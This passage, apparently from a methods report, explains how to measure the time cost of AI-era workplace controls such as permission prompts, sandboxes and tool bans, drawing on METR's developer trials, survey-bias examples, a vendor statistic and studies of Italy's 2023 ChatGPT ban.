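People can answer "three times faster" and "1.4 times as valuable" without contradicting themselves, because AI changes which tasks they take on. METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) explains this with the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

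> gain on the old tasks = (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 + 4 × ½) = 8 ÷ 6, or 33%
>
> gain on the new tasks = (4 × 1 + 8 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 + 8 × ½) = 12 ÷ 8, or 50%

The gain in value normally lies between these if people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their tasks well. The first figure leaves out the benefit of shifting toward tasks that AI has made faster. The second counts each extra pull request as if the engineer would have been willing to spend a full hour on it. For example, if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or 41%.

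The gap between the gain in speed and the gain in value grows when AI greatly reduces the time a task takes. Suppose someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI has no effect on the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it, a speed gain of 3.9 times. If the website hardly matters, the gain in value is close to zero.

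The choice of survey question affects how much output a control appears to take away. If a ban removed all AI tools for a week and the speed figure of 3 were right, the company would lose two-thirds of the week's output (1 − 1/3). A value figure of 2 implies a loss of half, and 1.4 implies 29%. Somebody who wanted the ban lifted would therefore have reason to ask about speed. An employer that cares about useful work should ask about value and give the lower figures more weight.

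The value questions have problems too. The months and fraction questions were meant to give matching answers, so that someone who needs two months would also say they would have produced half the value, but METR found a meaningful gap between the two sets of answers. Value is also harder to judge than time, and METR reports that different people found different versions the most intuitive.

The most extreme answers look doubtful. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR could see public output from two of them and is confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff gave lower value estimates than any other subgroup. They knew that METR had earlier found that developers overestimated how much time AI saved them, which may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect.

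METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains, because they may give less biased answers than the employees. Asking a manager how much a safety control slows employees down would work only if the manager neither introduced the control nor has a project running late because of it.

### The people who don't reply

About 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The rate was far higher among its staff and their contacts, who were also in the sample. Around 70% of participants were paid, on average $200 each, so a lack of payment doesn't fully explain the low response to the emails. METR acknowledges that people who complete such a survey may have thought unusually hard about the subject or have unusual views on AI.

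A large number of replies doesn't solve this. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about ten million ballots before the US presidential election and got more than two million back. From these it predicted an easy win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. The mailing list had too many better-off households. But in *Why the 1936 Literary Digest Poll Failed* (1988), Peverill Squire used a 1937 Gallup survey to conclude that the magazine would at least have predicted the right winner if everyone on the list had replied.

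The error in an average depends on how many people are missing and how different they are:

> error = share who did not reply × (average of those who replied − average of those who did not)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers reply to a survey, and they lose an average of 60 minutes a week to a control, while the other 800 lose an average of 15. The true average is 24 minutes, so the survey's estimate of 60 is 0.8 × (60 − 15) = 36 minutes too high. A reminder that raised replies to 400 would reduce the error only if the new respondents lost less time on average than the first 200.

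With a 2% response rate, the replies alone provide almost no information about the whole group. If 60% of respondents say that prompts delayed them, the share of the whole group that was delayed could be anywhere from 1.2% (if nobody else was) to 99.2% (if everybody else was). Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires information from outside the survey. With an 80% response rate, the same result would put the share between 48% and 68%.

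An employer's logs usually cover people who ignored the survey, so an analyst can check whether respondents saw more prompts, answered them more slowly or switched them off more often than everyone else. If respondents saw twice as many prompts, the analyst can reweight the replies to match the whole workforce. Weighting won't correct for differences the logs don't show, such as how much each interruption bothers people.

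Discarding poor answers is another form of selection, so the plan should include the rules for it. METR published its scoring system, which gave points for problems such as contradictory estimates, and used it to remove 10 of 359 respondents. Only about a third of respondents had no flagged answers. Most of METR's main findings didn't depend on where it set the cutoff, but the median for speed did.

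### Where Aikido's 15% comes from

A vendor's statistic shows how several of these problems can combine. Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* reports that 15% of engineering time is lost to triaging alerts, or sorting security tools' warnings into real problems and false alarms. It puts the annual cost at $20 million for an organization with 1,000 developers.

Aikido sells security software, including a feature called AutoTriage, and says one of the feature's main goals is to reduce the number of low-value alerts. The company therefore gains from a high estimate. The report's author, Sooraj Shah, is Aikido's content marketing lead. A research firm, Sapio Research, surveyed 450 people in Europe and the United States for the report.

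The 15% is the average answer, 6.1 hours a week, divided by a 40-hour week. Respondents estimated those hours from memory or impressions, and no system measured them. The $20 million is the same estimate multiplied by a cost per developer, so it adds no evidence. Aikido's summary page includes the wording of several other questions but not the one about hours, so readers can't judge whether that question offered answer ranges or assumed that the time was wasted.

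The result also depends on who answered. Aikido describes the sample as 150 developers, 150 security leaders and 150 application security engineers. If the question was about software engineers' time in general, most respondents were estimating the time of people in a different job. If they reported their own time, the average includes specialists for whom checking alerts is a core duty. Suppose developers spend 2 hours a week on alerts, security leaders 4.3 and application security engineers 12. The average is 6.1 hours, about 15% of a 40-hour week, but developers lose only 5% of theirs.

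"Lost" is a strong word for all 6.1 hours. By Aikido's own figures, false positives account for 72% of that time, or about 4.4 hours, which is 11% of a 40-hour week. The other 1.7 hours went to alerts that were not false alarms. Security tools still take up that time, but a better filter would not remove it, and it may have prevented damage.

Another headline result is that two-thirds of respondents bypass security, dismiss findings or delay fixes. It comes from a question about how dealing with false positives "affected your development practices", where people could select as many answers as they liked. The wording implies that practices were affected and that false positives were the cause. Developers who delay fixes because of a deadline could easily choose the answer about delaying fixes.

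*Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI* reports a much higher number, from a survey of 2,350 developers, security chiefs and application security managers commissioned by another security vendor, Checkmarx. It found that developers spend 49% of their week on security-related issues. Those issues can include writing secure code and fixing flaws, so the 49% doesn't contradict Aikido's 15%. But someone who wanted to show that security work is a burden could quote either figure as the time that security "takes". Aikido's survey shows only that a mixed group of developers and security staff estimated that checking alerts takes about six hours a week, which is a narrower claim than its headline.

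### A biased questionnaire and a fairer one

The questionnaire on the left below is an invented example for a company considering replacing permission prompts with a sandbox. It contains most of the faults described above, all of which raise the estimate. The version on the right covers the same topics.

| | Biased version | Fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the most annoying interruption a permission prompt has ever caused you? | On your most recent working day, did the coding agent ask for your permission to do anything? (Yes / No / I did not use the agent / I don't remember) |
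| 2 | How much time do you lose to prompts each week? (Under 2 hours / 2–4 / 4–6 / 6–8 / Over 8) | On that day, about how many minutes did you spend on each of these? Enter 0 if none. (a) Reading and answering prompts (b) Waiting because of a prompt, with nothing else useful to do (c) Getting back to what you had been doing |
| 3 | Permission prompts slow me down. (Strongly agree to strongly disagree) | Compared with working in the sandbox, how did prompts affect the amount of useful work you finished that day? (Much less / Somewhat less / No difference / Somewhat more / Much more / I can't compare) |
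| 4 | How have unnecessary prompts harmed your work? Select all that apply. (Missed deadlines / Lost concentration / Abandoned tasks) | In the last five working days, did any of these happen because of a prompt? Answer yes, no or not sure for each. (a) I gave up on a task (b) I used a workaround (c) I stopped an action I did not want (d) I noticed a mistake |
| 5 | Would you support replacing prompts with a smarter system that keeps you productive? | Which would you choose for the next month? (Permission prompts / The sandbox / No preference) |

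A security department could bias the same survey the other way by opening with a story about a deleted database, asking whether people agree that "prompts help me work safely", and offering time ranges that end at "over 10 minutes a week".

The fairer version asks about the most recent working day because people can reconstruct a single day more easily than a typical week. One day may be unusual, so the company should send the survey to different people on different days of the week. To get a weekly figure, the analyst has to include the days when people didn't use the agent or saw no prompts, and count them as zero.

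Item 3 states the baseline and includes the option "I can't compare" so that people who have never tried the sandbox don't have to invent an answer. Item 4 lists two drawbacks and two benefits, each with its own yes or no, so that nobody has to search a list of complaints for one that fits. The two benefits count toward the prompts' protection, not their friction cost.

Before sending out the survey, the analyst can ask a few developers to explain each draft question in their own words. If one of them counts the time an agent waited during their lunch under item 2(b), that item needs rewording.

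No wording is perfectly neutral, but a company can measure how much its wording affects the answers by randomly giving people different versions. It should also randomize the order of the answers in items 3 and 5 and the order of the four events in item 4. For item 2, half of the respondents might see "spend" and the other half "lose". The company should specify both versions in its plan in advance and commit to reporting both results.

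Suppose 100 people answer each version of the question. Their answers average 9 minutes a day for "spend" and 12 for "lose", with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. The difference is 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7, so the survey is too small to show whether the wording mattered. With 1,000 people per version and the same averages and standard deviation, the interval would run from about 1.7 to 4.3.

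A small company may still learn enough to decide. Suppose the sandbox takes almost no time, so the earlier threshold of 30 minutes a week comes to 6 minutes a day. The intervals are about 6.1 to 11.9 minutes for "spend" and about 9.1 to 14.9 for "lose". Both are above the threshold, so either wording supports replacing the prompts. If the averages had been 4 and 8, the choice of verb would have determined which side of the threshold the estimate fell on. The company would then need to compare the answers with its logs or run a trial before acting on either number.

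## How far people's own estimates of lost time can be trusted

Even when a question contains no clues that push people toward an answer, they may not know how much time a control takes. To estimate that, a developer has to compare the week they had with the week they would have had without the control. The best-known evidence on how well developers make such comparisons comes from a trial of AI tools.

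### Faster in their own estimation, slower by the clock

At METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers. Each developer worked on a large open-source project they knew well, having contributed to it for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had five steps:

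1. Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and split long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible.
2. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each task to one of two conditions. In one, the developer could use any AI tools, or none. In the other, generative AI was off limits.
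4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and noted the active working time.
5. At the end of the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed the time their tasks took.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

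| Source of the estimate | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed AI had cut the time to 80, but the measured time was 119. The perception gap, the difference between self-reported and measured effects on the same people and tasks, was therefore 39 percentage points.

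Biased wording probably doesn't explain this. The final question asked how much AI had decreased or increased the time, and the instructions gave example answers for faster, slower and unchanged work.

The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task looked beforehand:

> ln(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × ln(forecast time without AI) + error
>
> change in time = e^β − 1

"AI allowed" is 1 or 0, so a β of about 0.174 gives the 19%. Simply dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The developers made their forecasts before the random assignment, so it can't have influenced the forecasts.

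The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, among developers who knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned that newer models or less familiar code could give a different result. METR has since run a follow-up, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that METR considers its evidence on newly recruited developers very weak because of selection effects.

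The developers' misjudgment is better supported than the slowdown. METR explains that the confidence interval for the measured effect came close to zero but was far from the developers' estimate. Even if AI had made no difference, their estimate would have been off by 20 percentage points. METR also expects the misjudgment to hold in more settings than the 19% slowdown. But this was one trial of 16 people who were not randomly sampled, so the size of the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

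### Good at timing a task, poor at judging a tool

The "measured" times in this trial were also self-reports. The developers wrote down how long they spent on each task, and the researchers calculated the effect of AI from those notes. To check the notes, the researchers repeated the calculation using the length of the screen recordings. For the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the notes.

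People who misjudged the effect of AI by 39 points had therefore recorded their working times accurately enough to reveal the mistake. They had notes of those times, but to judge AI's effect they had to imagine how long the tasks they did with AI allowed would have taken without it. The two sets of times agree on average, though, and individual notes may have been less accurate. For a separate analysis of how developers spent their time, the researchers discarded any task where the two times differed by more than 20%.

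The developers were also fairly good at ranking tasks by how long they would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time (a third or more). An employer could reasonably ask developers which of five controls takes the most time, even if it doesn't trust their estimate for any one of them.

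The trial can also be read as a test of a control, because it banned AI on some tasks. With "AI allowed" as the baseline, the developers' final estimates imply that the ban made tasks 25% longer (100 minutes instead of 80), but the measured times imply that it made them about 16% shorter (100 minutes instead of 119). An employer that had asked these developers about the friction cost of a ban would have been told that it wasted a substantial amount of time, when it actually saved time. With better tools, a ban could easily slow work by as much as the developers thought, or more.

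### Perceived and objective results across many studies

The review by Wittig and colleagues, described earlier, provides weaker evidence of the same pattern. Of the results based on perceptions, 71.1% were positive, compared with 54.5% of those based on objective measures, a difference of 16.6 percentage points. If all 167 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 2 to 31 points.

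Many of the results aren't independent, because they come from the same papers and so share participants and a tool. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the interval shows, and a corrected interval could well include zero. This is why Wittig and colleagues call their comparison exploratory.

The 16.6 points also can't be compared with METR's 39, because the 16.6 is a difference in how often results were positive and the 39 is a difference in the size of an effect. A study that found AI saved 2% of people's time and one that found it saved 50% would both count as positive. The review also mostly compares different studies, so it doesn't measure a perception gap.

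### Editor logs beside a survey

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs with survey answers. The logs covered 800 users of JetBrains code editors from October 2022 to October 2024. Half of them had adopted the company's AI assistant by April 2024, and the other half never used it. The survey covered 62 developers who used AI tools.

| | What the survey respondents said | Monthly trend in the logs, AI users | Monthly trend in the logs, non-users |
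|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82.3% said it had increased | +587 characters typed | +75 |
| Editing their own code | 43.5% said more, 50% no change | +102 deletions | +7.6 |
| Switching context | 25.8% said more, 21% less, 53.2% no change | +6.4 returns to the editor window | −7.6 |

The researchers conclude that AI changes work in ways that developers often don't notice. That is plausible, especially since few people would notice a change this gradual. If the monthly number of returns rises by 6.4 each month, then after two years it is about 150 higher, which is roughly seven extra window switches per working day.

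But the study can't show that any particular developer was wrong, because the survey respondents were not the people in the logs. Only 67 of the 1,231 people invited completed the survey, and the most common tool among the respondents the researchers kept was ChatGPT, not the JetBrains assistant. The survey and the logs also measured different things. The survey defined context switching as moving between tasks or thought processes, while the logs counted returns to the editor from another window. A developer who checks the documentation for one function ten times adds ten to the log but may correctly say they never changed tasks.

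An employer could make the same mistake by surveying one department about prompts and taking logs from another. If the survey gave 40 minutes a week and the logs 15, the surveyed employees could be exaggerating, or their department could get more prompts.

### Security habits that people can and can't report

*Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared survey answers with recorded behavior for 122 people in a six-week field study. The two correlated for only a few behaviors, most of which involved a specific action that people had to take regularly. The researchers concluded that several important behaviors weren't noticeable enough for people to report accurately.

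Answering a permission prompt is a specific, regular action, so people may be able to report it. But they have nothing to remember when a setting approves the prompt automatically, or when they have stopped attempting a task because the agent always gets blocked.

Even a clear correlation wouldn't mean the reported minutes were accurate. If every developer reported exactly three times their true loss, the correlation would be perfect and the total would be three times too high. A correlation can also differ reliably from zero and still be very weak. With 122 people, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass the usual significance test, but at that level one measure accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

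In *Asking for a Friend*, Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied amounts as well as correlations. They had records of how quickly four programs, including Flash and Firefox, were updated on 517,932 computers running Symantec's home antivirus software. They showed 2,092 survey respondents the messages that had announced those updates. Some respondents said how soon they would install the update themselves, and others said what they would recommend to a friend.

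Respondents typically advised a friend to update immediately and said they would do so themselves within a week. According to the records, most people took up to a few weeks. The researchers hoped asking about a friend would make the question less personal and the answers more neutral, but those answers were further from actual behavior. A company that asks "What should a colleague do when a prompt appears?" may likewise learn what people consider good practice instead of what they do.

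Some of the gap may come from differences between the survey and the records rather than from respondents' error. The records measured time from an update's release, while respondents reported how long they took after seeing the message. Someone who was away for two weeks and updated on the first day back would count as slow in the records but could truthfully answer "the first time I saw this message." The respondents were also different people from those in the records, and they were surveyed in 2018, years after the updates, which dated from 2009 to 2012. The researchers doubt that this delay explains the result, because they found no consistent change in updating speed over the years the records cover.

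The errors were consistent for general habits. People who usually updated quickly installed the next update faster in both data sets, but the relationship was stronger in the survey than in the records. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the survey and the records for details of the message, such as its length or whether it mentioned a restart. A survey may therefore show that developers who dislike prompts are more likely to switch them off, but it is a poor way to find out whether a shorter prompt would save time. The company could learn that by giving some developers the shorter version.

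### Whether the error carries over to controls

Using METR's 39-point gap to correct a survey about prompts would be a mistake, because the trial concerned a tool that people expected to help them. If developers say that prompts add 10% to their working time, the trial gives no basis for raising that figure to 49% or for lowering it to −29%, which would mean that prompts make work much faster.

Several explanations of why the developers misjudged AI fit the trial. Whether people overestimate or underestimate the time they lose to prompts depends on which explanation is right.

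People's estimates may be wrong because they report what they expected. The developers' estimate after the study (20%) was close to their forecasts (24%), as if weeks of experience had barely changed their minds. If so, developers who expect prompts to be a nuisance would report a large loss regardless of how much time they actually lost.

People may also mistake ease for speed. Some of the developers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. If easy work seems quick, irritating work should seem slow, and people would again overestimate the time prompts take. In the email experiment by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, interrupted people finished sooner but felt more stress and frustration.

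A third possibility is that people overlook time they spend checking and waiting. When AI was allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Dealing with a prompt is also mostly checking and waiting, so if this explanation is right, people would underestimate the time it takes.

Yan's experiment with permission rules comes close to testing people's estimates of lost time, because it recorded both intervention time and participants' ratings of effort. But effort ratings aren't time estimates, so the experiment can't show whether participants overestimated the time they lost.

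Memory also adds errors in both directions. A developer who lost an hour to a blocked deployment in March may still have it in mind when asked in June about a typical week, and so overestimate the time lost. An hour lost once a quarter averages less than five minutes a week. People also stop noticing what they do by habit, so a developer who clicks "approve" forty times a week may honestly report spending no time on prompts.

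Another reason people often don't report workarounds is that admitting to them can be embarrassing or risky. In *I never reuse passwords!*, Abels, Smith and Ortloff developed a scale to measure how far participants in security and privacy studies give answers that make them look good. A developer who shares a login to avoid a week's wait for access has reason to leave out both the sharing and the time it took to arrange.

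People also can't report time that someone else loses. *Vibe Coding* cites records on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that analyzes software teams' data. In those records, individual gains from AI persisted, but the time spent on code review grew several times faster. A survey of the people writing the code could show that they had all gained time while their reviewers were falling behind. A survey about a compulsory review rule could likewise miss the reviewers' lost time if it includes only the people whose work is under review.

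The table applies these reasons to the parts of the cost formula. The directions are expectations because the studies above did not measure them for AI controls.

| Part of the cost | Likely error in self-report | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Handling | Too high when prompts are annoying, too low once answering them is a habit | Prompt timestamps |
| Waiting | Too high if people include time when they were doing other work | Activity in other windows while the prompt was open |
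| Recovery | Too high if people mistake irritation for lost time, too low if they don't notice the delay | Time to the first action in the previous window |
| Blocked work | Too low for tasks that people no longer attempt | Output of similar teams without the control |
| Workarounds | Too low, because people hide them | Settings and access records |
| Setup and review | Too low if the survey leaves out administrators and reviewers | Those people's own records |

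These errors can cancel out, leaving a correct total with a wrong breakdown. In the earlier example, each developer lost an hour a week: about 7 minutes to handling prompts, 33 to waiting and recovery, and 20 to blocked work and workarounds. Suppose a developer reports 35, 25 and 0 minutes for the same three categories. The total is still 60, but the employer would conclude that handling is the biggest problem and rewrite the prompts, which could save at most 7 minutes.

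### What only people can report

Annoyance is a feeling, so the natural way to measure it is to ask people. But the question should be about annoyance, and the analyst shouldn't convert the answers into minutes. A control that takes three minutes a week but infuriates everyone may still be worth replacing, because it makes people less willing to follow other rules.

Self-report can also show whether people plan to get around a control before they do it. Stated intentions predict some security behavior. In *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016) compared a questionnaire about security intentions with people's behavior in three experiments. Among other things, people who scored higher on awareness were better at identifying phishing. If a third of developers say they will switch off the prompts when a deadline approaches, a company should take that seriously without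 assuming that exactly a third will do it. The true share could be higher, because some people won't admit to such a plan.

People can also explain what a log leaves ambiguous. Suppose a developer closes an agent's session after the second block. The log would look the same whether they had finished the task, given up, or moved the work to a personal account. One open question, such as "What did you do next?", can distinguish these cases without requiring the developer to estimate anything.

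### Correcting answers with a logged subsample

If a survey's errors are consistent, an analyst can measure them in a small group and correct everyone's answers, which is called calibration. Suppose 600 developers report spending an average of 45 minutes a week reading and answering prompts. The company randomly picks 60 of them and, with their consent, compares their answers with prompt timestamps for the same week. These 60 report an average of 50 minutes, but the timestamps show an average of 20.

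> calibrated average = everyone's reported average × (subsample's logged average ÷ subsample's reported average)
>
> = 45 × (20 ÷ 50) = 18 minutes

The correction is itself uncertain because multiplying each person's answer by 0.4 won't exactly reproduce their logged time. If the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the calibrated average is about 15 to 21 minutes, which is still far more informative than the uncorrected average of 45 minutes.

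The factor of 0.4 applies only to what the log measured. If the same developers report 25 minutes of recovery, the analyst has no basis for cutting that to 10, because people may exaggerate handling time and underestimate recovery time. The analyst needs to check the recovery estimate separately or give the total a wide range.

Each control also needs its own correction factor. Suppose developers who work with prompts report losing 50 minutes and the logs record 20, while developers who use a sandbox report losing 10 and the logs record 12. The reported difference between the controls is 40 minutes, but the logged difference is 8. Pooling the two groups gives a single factor of 32 ÷ 60, or about 0.53, which reduces the reported difference to about 21 minutes. That is still more than twice the logged difference, because developers overstated the time lost to prompts and slightly understated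 the time lost to the sandbox.

The company should choose the subsample at random, because volunteers may be unusually careful about their time, which would make everyone's answers look more accurate than they are. It should also collect the survey answers before showing anyone their logs, since people who have seen the correct figure will probably repeat it.

### Short diaries

A diary can record what the logs don't. Grawemeyer and Johnson, in *Using and managing multiple passwords*, had participants keep a diary to study their password use in daily life. For an AI control, a developer could spend two or three days noting each blocked task, what they did instead and how long it took. Entries made within minutes rely much less on memory than an end-of-quarter survey.

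Keeping a diary takes time too, and may make people notice prompts they would otherwise have forgotten. Asking a short question after one in ten prompts, chosen at random, limits both problems. A developer with 40 prompts a week would answer about four questions, which would take a minute at 15 seconds each. The analyst should leave that minute out of the friction cost.

In METR's trial, developers gave useful figures when they wrote down how long a task had taken, but misleading ones when they estimated how much AI had changed that time. This suggests that diary entries should record the start, the finish and any breaks, and never an estimate of "time lost to the control". If developers keep the diary both with and without the control, the analyst can calculate the difference instead of asking them to guess it.

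## Comparing work with and without the control

Comparing times with and without a control is fair only if the developers don't choose when the control applies. Someone who keeps prompts on for difficult work and switches them off for routine work will record longer times with prompts, even if the prompts take no time. The strongest designs randomly assign when the control applies.

### Randomizing tasks, people or teams

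An employer can randomize individual tasks, as METR did in its first trial of AI tools. When a developer picks up a task, a script randomly assigns the agent either to ask for permission or to run in a sandbox. Every developer works under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. This design suits controls that an employer can switch on and off quickly and that have no effect once the task ends. It doesn't suit a ban on a tool, because people need time to find other ways of working. It also works badly if settings carry over, since a developer who clicks "don't ask again" on Monday will see fewer prompts on Tuesday.

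Randomizing people avoids most of this carryover and leaves time for learning. In a two-month trial, the analyst can report separately on the first two weeks, when people are still getting used to the control.

Randomizing whole teams suits controls with spillover, meaning effects on people who don't have the control. Suppose a company requires senior engineers to review AI-written code from half of its junior developers. The seniors then have less time to help the other half, who also slow down. As a result, the difference between the halves understates the friction cost. In a trial of approval prompts, a developer who has them might ask a colleague who doesn't to run a command. Assigning whole teams keeps most of these effects within one group.

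Randomization makes the people in each arm comparable, but the control can still change which prompts they see. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan warns about this when comparing how often people approved overreach. Participants who wrote their own rules saw an action only if their rule was "ask", while the other groups saw all seven overreaching actions. Time per prompt has the same problem, because a control that removes the easy prompts will raise the average even if it lowers the total time. To measure the friction cost of the control as people actually use it, the analyst should compare total time across everyone in each arm, including people who later switched the control off.

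### METR's second trial

METR (2026) describes how a randomized trial can go wrong. In August 2025, METR began a second trial of AI tools, with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. As before, developers submitted their tasks and METR randomly chose which ones allowed AI.

For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI allowed (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger and considers its data only very weak evidence of the size, for several reasons:

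- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.
- When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if AI was off limits. One finished none of those tasks.
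- Some said the quality of their work differed between the conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.
- Some worked on other things while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to estimate how much the missing people and tasks might matter. The overall speedup was 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant data was missing and that the missing half had some of the largest speedups, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored a large speedup and stresses that this can't correct for data nobody collected, but the exercise shows that plausible amounts of selection could more than triple the estimate.

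### When people refuse the control

In METR's trial, people who valued AI highly avoided the arm without it. Similarly, people who hate a safety control may refuse the arm of a trial that has it, and they may also be the people it slows down most.

Suppose 30 of 100 developers lose 90 minutes a week to prompts and the other 70 lose 10 minutes, for an average of 34 minutes. If 20 of the 30 refuse to take part, the remaining 80 lose an average of 20 minutes. With the 30-minute threshold from the earlier plan, those refusals would reverse the decision. The bias can also go the other way. An invitation to "try working without prompts" will attract people who dislike them, so the estimate will be too high for the workforce as a whole.

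Unfinished tasks can make a control appear to save time. Suppose each arm has 100 tasks. Without the control, 90 take 1 hour and 10 take 6 hours, so the average is 1.5 hours. With the control, the short tasks take 1.1 hours and developers abandon the long ones, so the average finished task takes 1.1 hours. An analyst who looks only at finished tasks would conclude that the control cut task time by 27%, even though it slowed the short tasks and prevented the long ones from being finished.

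An employer can reduce these problems by drawing tasks from the team's existing queue instead of asking developers to submit them. It should also report how many people and tasks dropped out of each arm, and have someone rate the quality of the work without knowing which arm it came from. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials where everyone gets the same tasks. It notes that randomizing people would reduce the problem of withheld tasks but worsen the problem of people refusing to take part.

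### One developer, several agents

If a developer runs three agents during the same hour, adding up the time spent on each task counts that hour three times. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoids this by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message, regardless of how many agents they were using. It covered 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff members. Under this method, someone who writes to one agent at 9:02, another at 9:06 and the first again at 9:14 is counted as working for 20 minutes, whereas timing each agent separately would give 30.

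Ten-minute windows are too coarse to measure prompts that take a few seconds, and clicking "approve" is different from typing a message. But an employer can apply the same principle by measuring each person's total intervention time and finished work per day, instead of time per task.

The staff member who ran the most agents at once also had the largest estimated time savings. METR can't establish that one caused the other, but it suspects its earlier trial understated what AI can do because developers worked on one task at a time. The same limit could make a trial overstate or understate the time lost to prompts. A waiting prompt wastes less time if the developer is busy with another agent, but five agents can produce five times as many prompts. A trial should therefore let people run as many agents as they normally do.

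### Introducing a control in stages

Many employers introduce a control to a few teams at a time. If they draw the order at random, the teams still waiting serve as a comparison group. Suppose 12 teams are moving from prompts to a sandbox, three teams every two weeks. In the first two weeks, the analyst can compare the three teams that have the sandbox with the nine that don't. Later comparisons should also use only waiting teams as the comparison group, because teams that switched early may still be getting faster. Once the last teams switch, no comparison group is left, so this design can't measure long-term effects well.

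If managers choose the order, they may start with the teams that complain most. The analyst can then compare how much each group changed, which is called difference-in-differences:

> effect = change in the group with the new control − change in the group without it

The calculation for the university's two-digit login codes worked this way, and it also depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

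### Three estimates of one ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. Two research teams studied the ban by comparing Italian users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with users in nearby countries. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Code* that a sudden ban affects everyone at once, so there is less self-selection than when people choose whether to adopt a tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) and later replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

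| Analysis | Comparison countries | Period after the ban began | Main estimate for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Austria, France | 2 business days | Releases fell by about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Austria, France, Spain | 4 business days | No systematic change in overall output for experienced developers, and more output from less experienced ones |
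| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 4 weeks of the ban and 4 weeks after it | Productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban |

The 50% drop is small in absolute terms because most developers rarely publish a release, which is a version of a program that is ready for others to download. The chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organization, and it had disappeared by the following business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in two groups of developers, and this was the only one of the eight results to reach the usual 5% significance level. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Releases were their preferred measure, which makes chance a somewhat less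 likely explanation, but anyone quoting the 50% figure should also mention the other seven results.

The two research teams also reached different conclusions about less experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that these developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban. Bonabi and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found that ChatGPT increases these developers' productivity the most, so a ban would hurt them most. The longer period is more relevant to an employer considering a lasting ban, because the first few days include work already under way and time spent finding alternatives. But the analyses also used different countries and measures, so the difference in period may not explain the disagreement.

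None of these figures measures the effect of a complete ban on AI, because GitHub Copilot remained available and the first version of the study found increased use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Bonabi and colleagues checked their own result for the effect of workarounds and concluded that it was probably small.

### Microsoft's comparison of adopters and non-adopters

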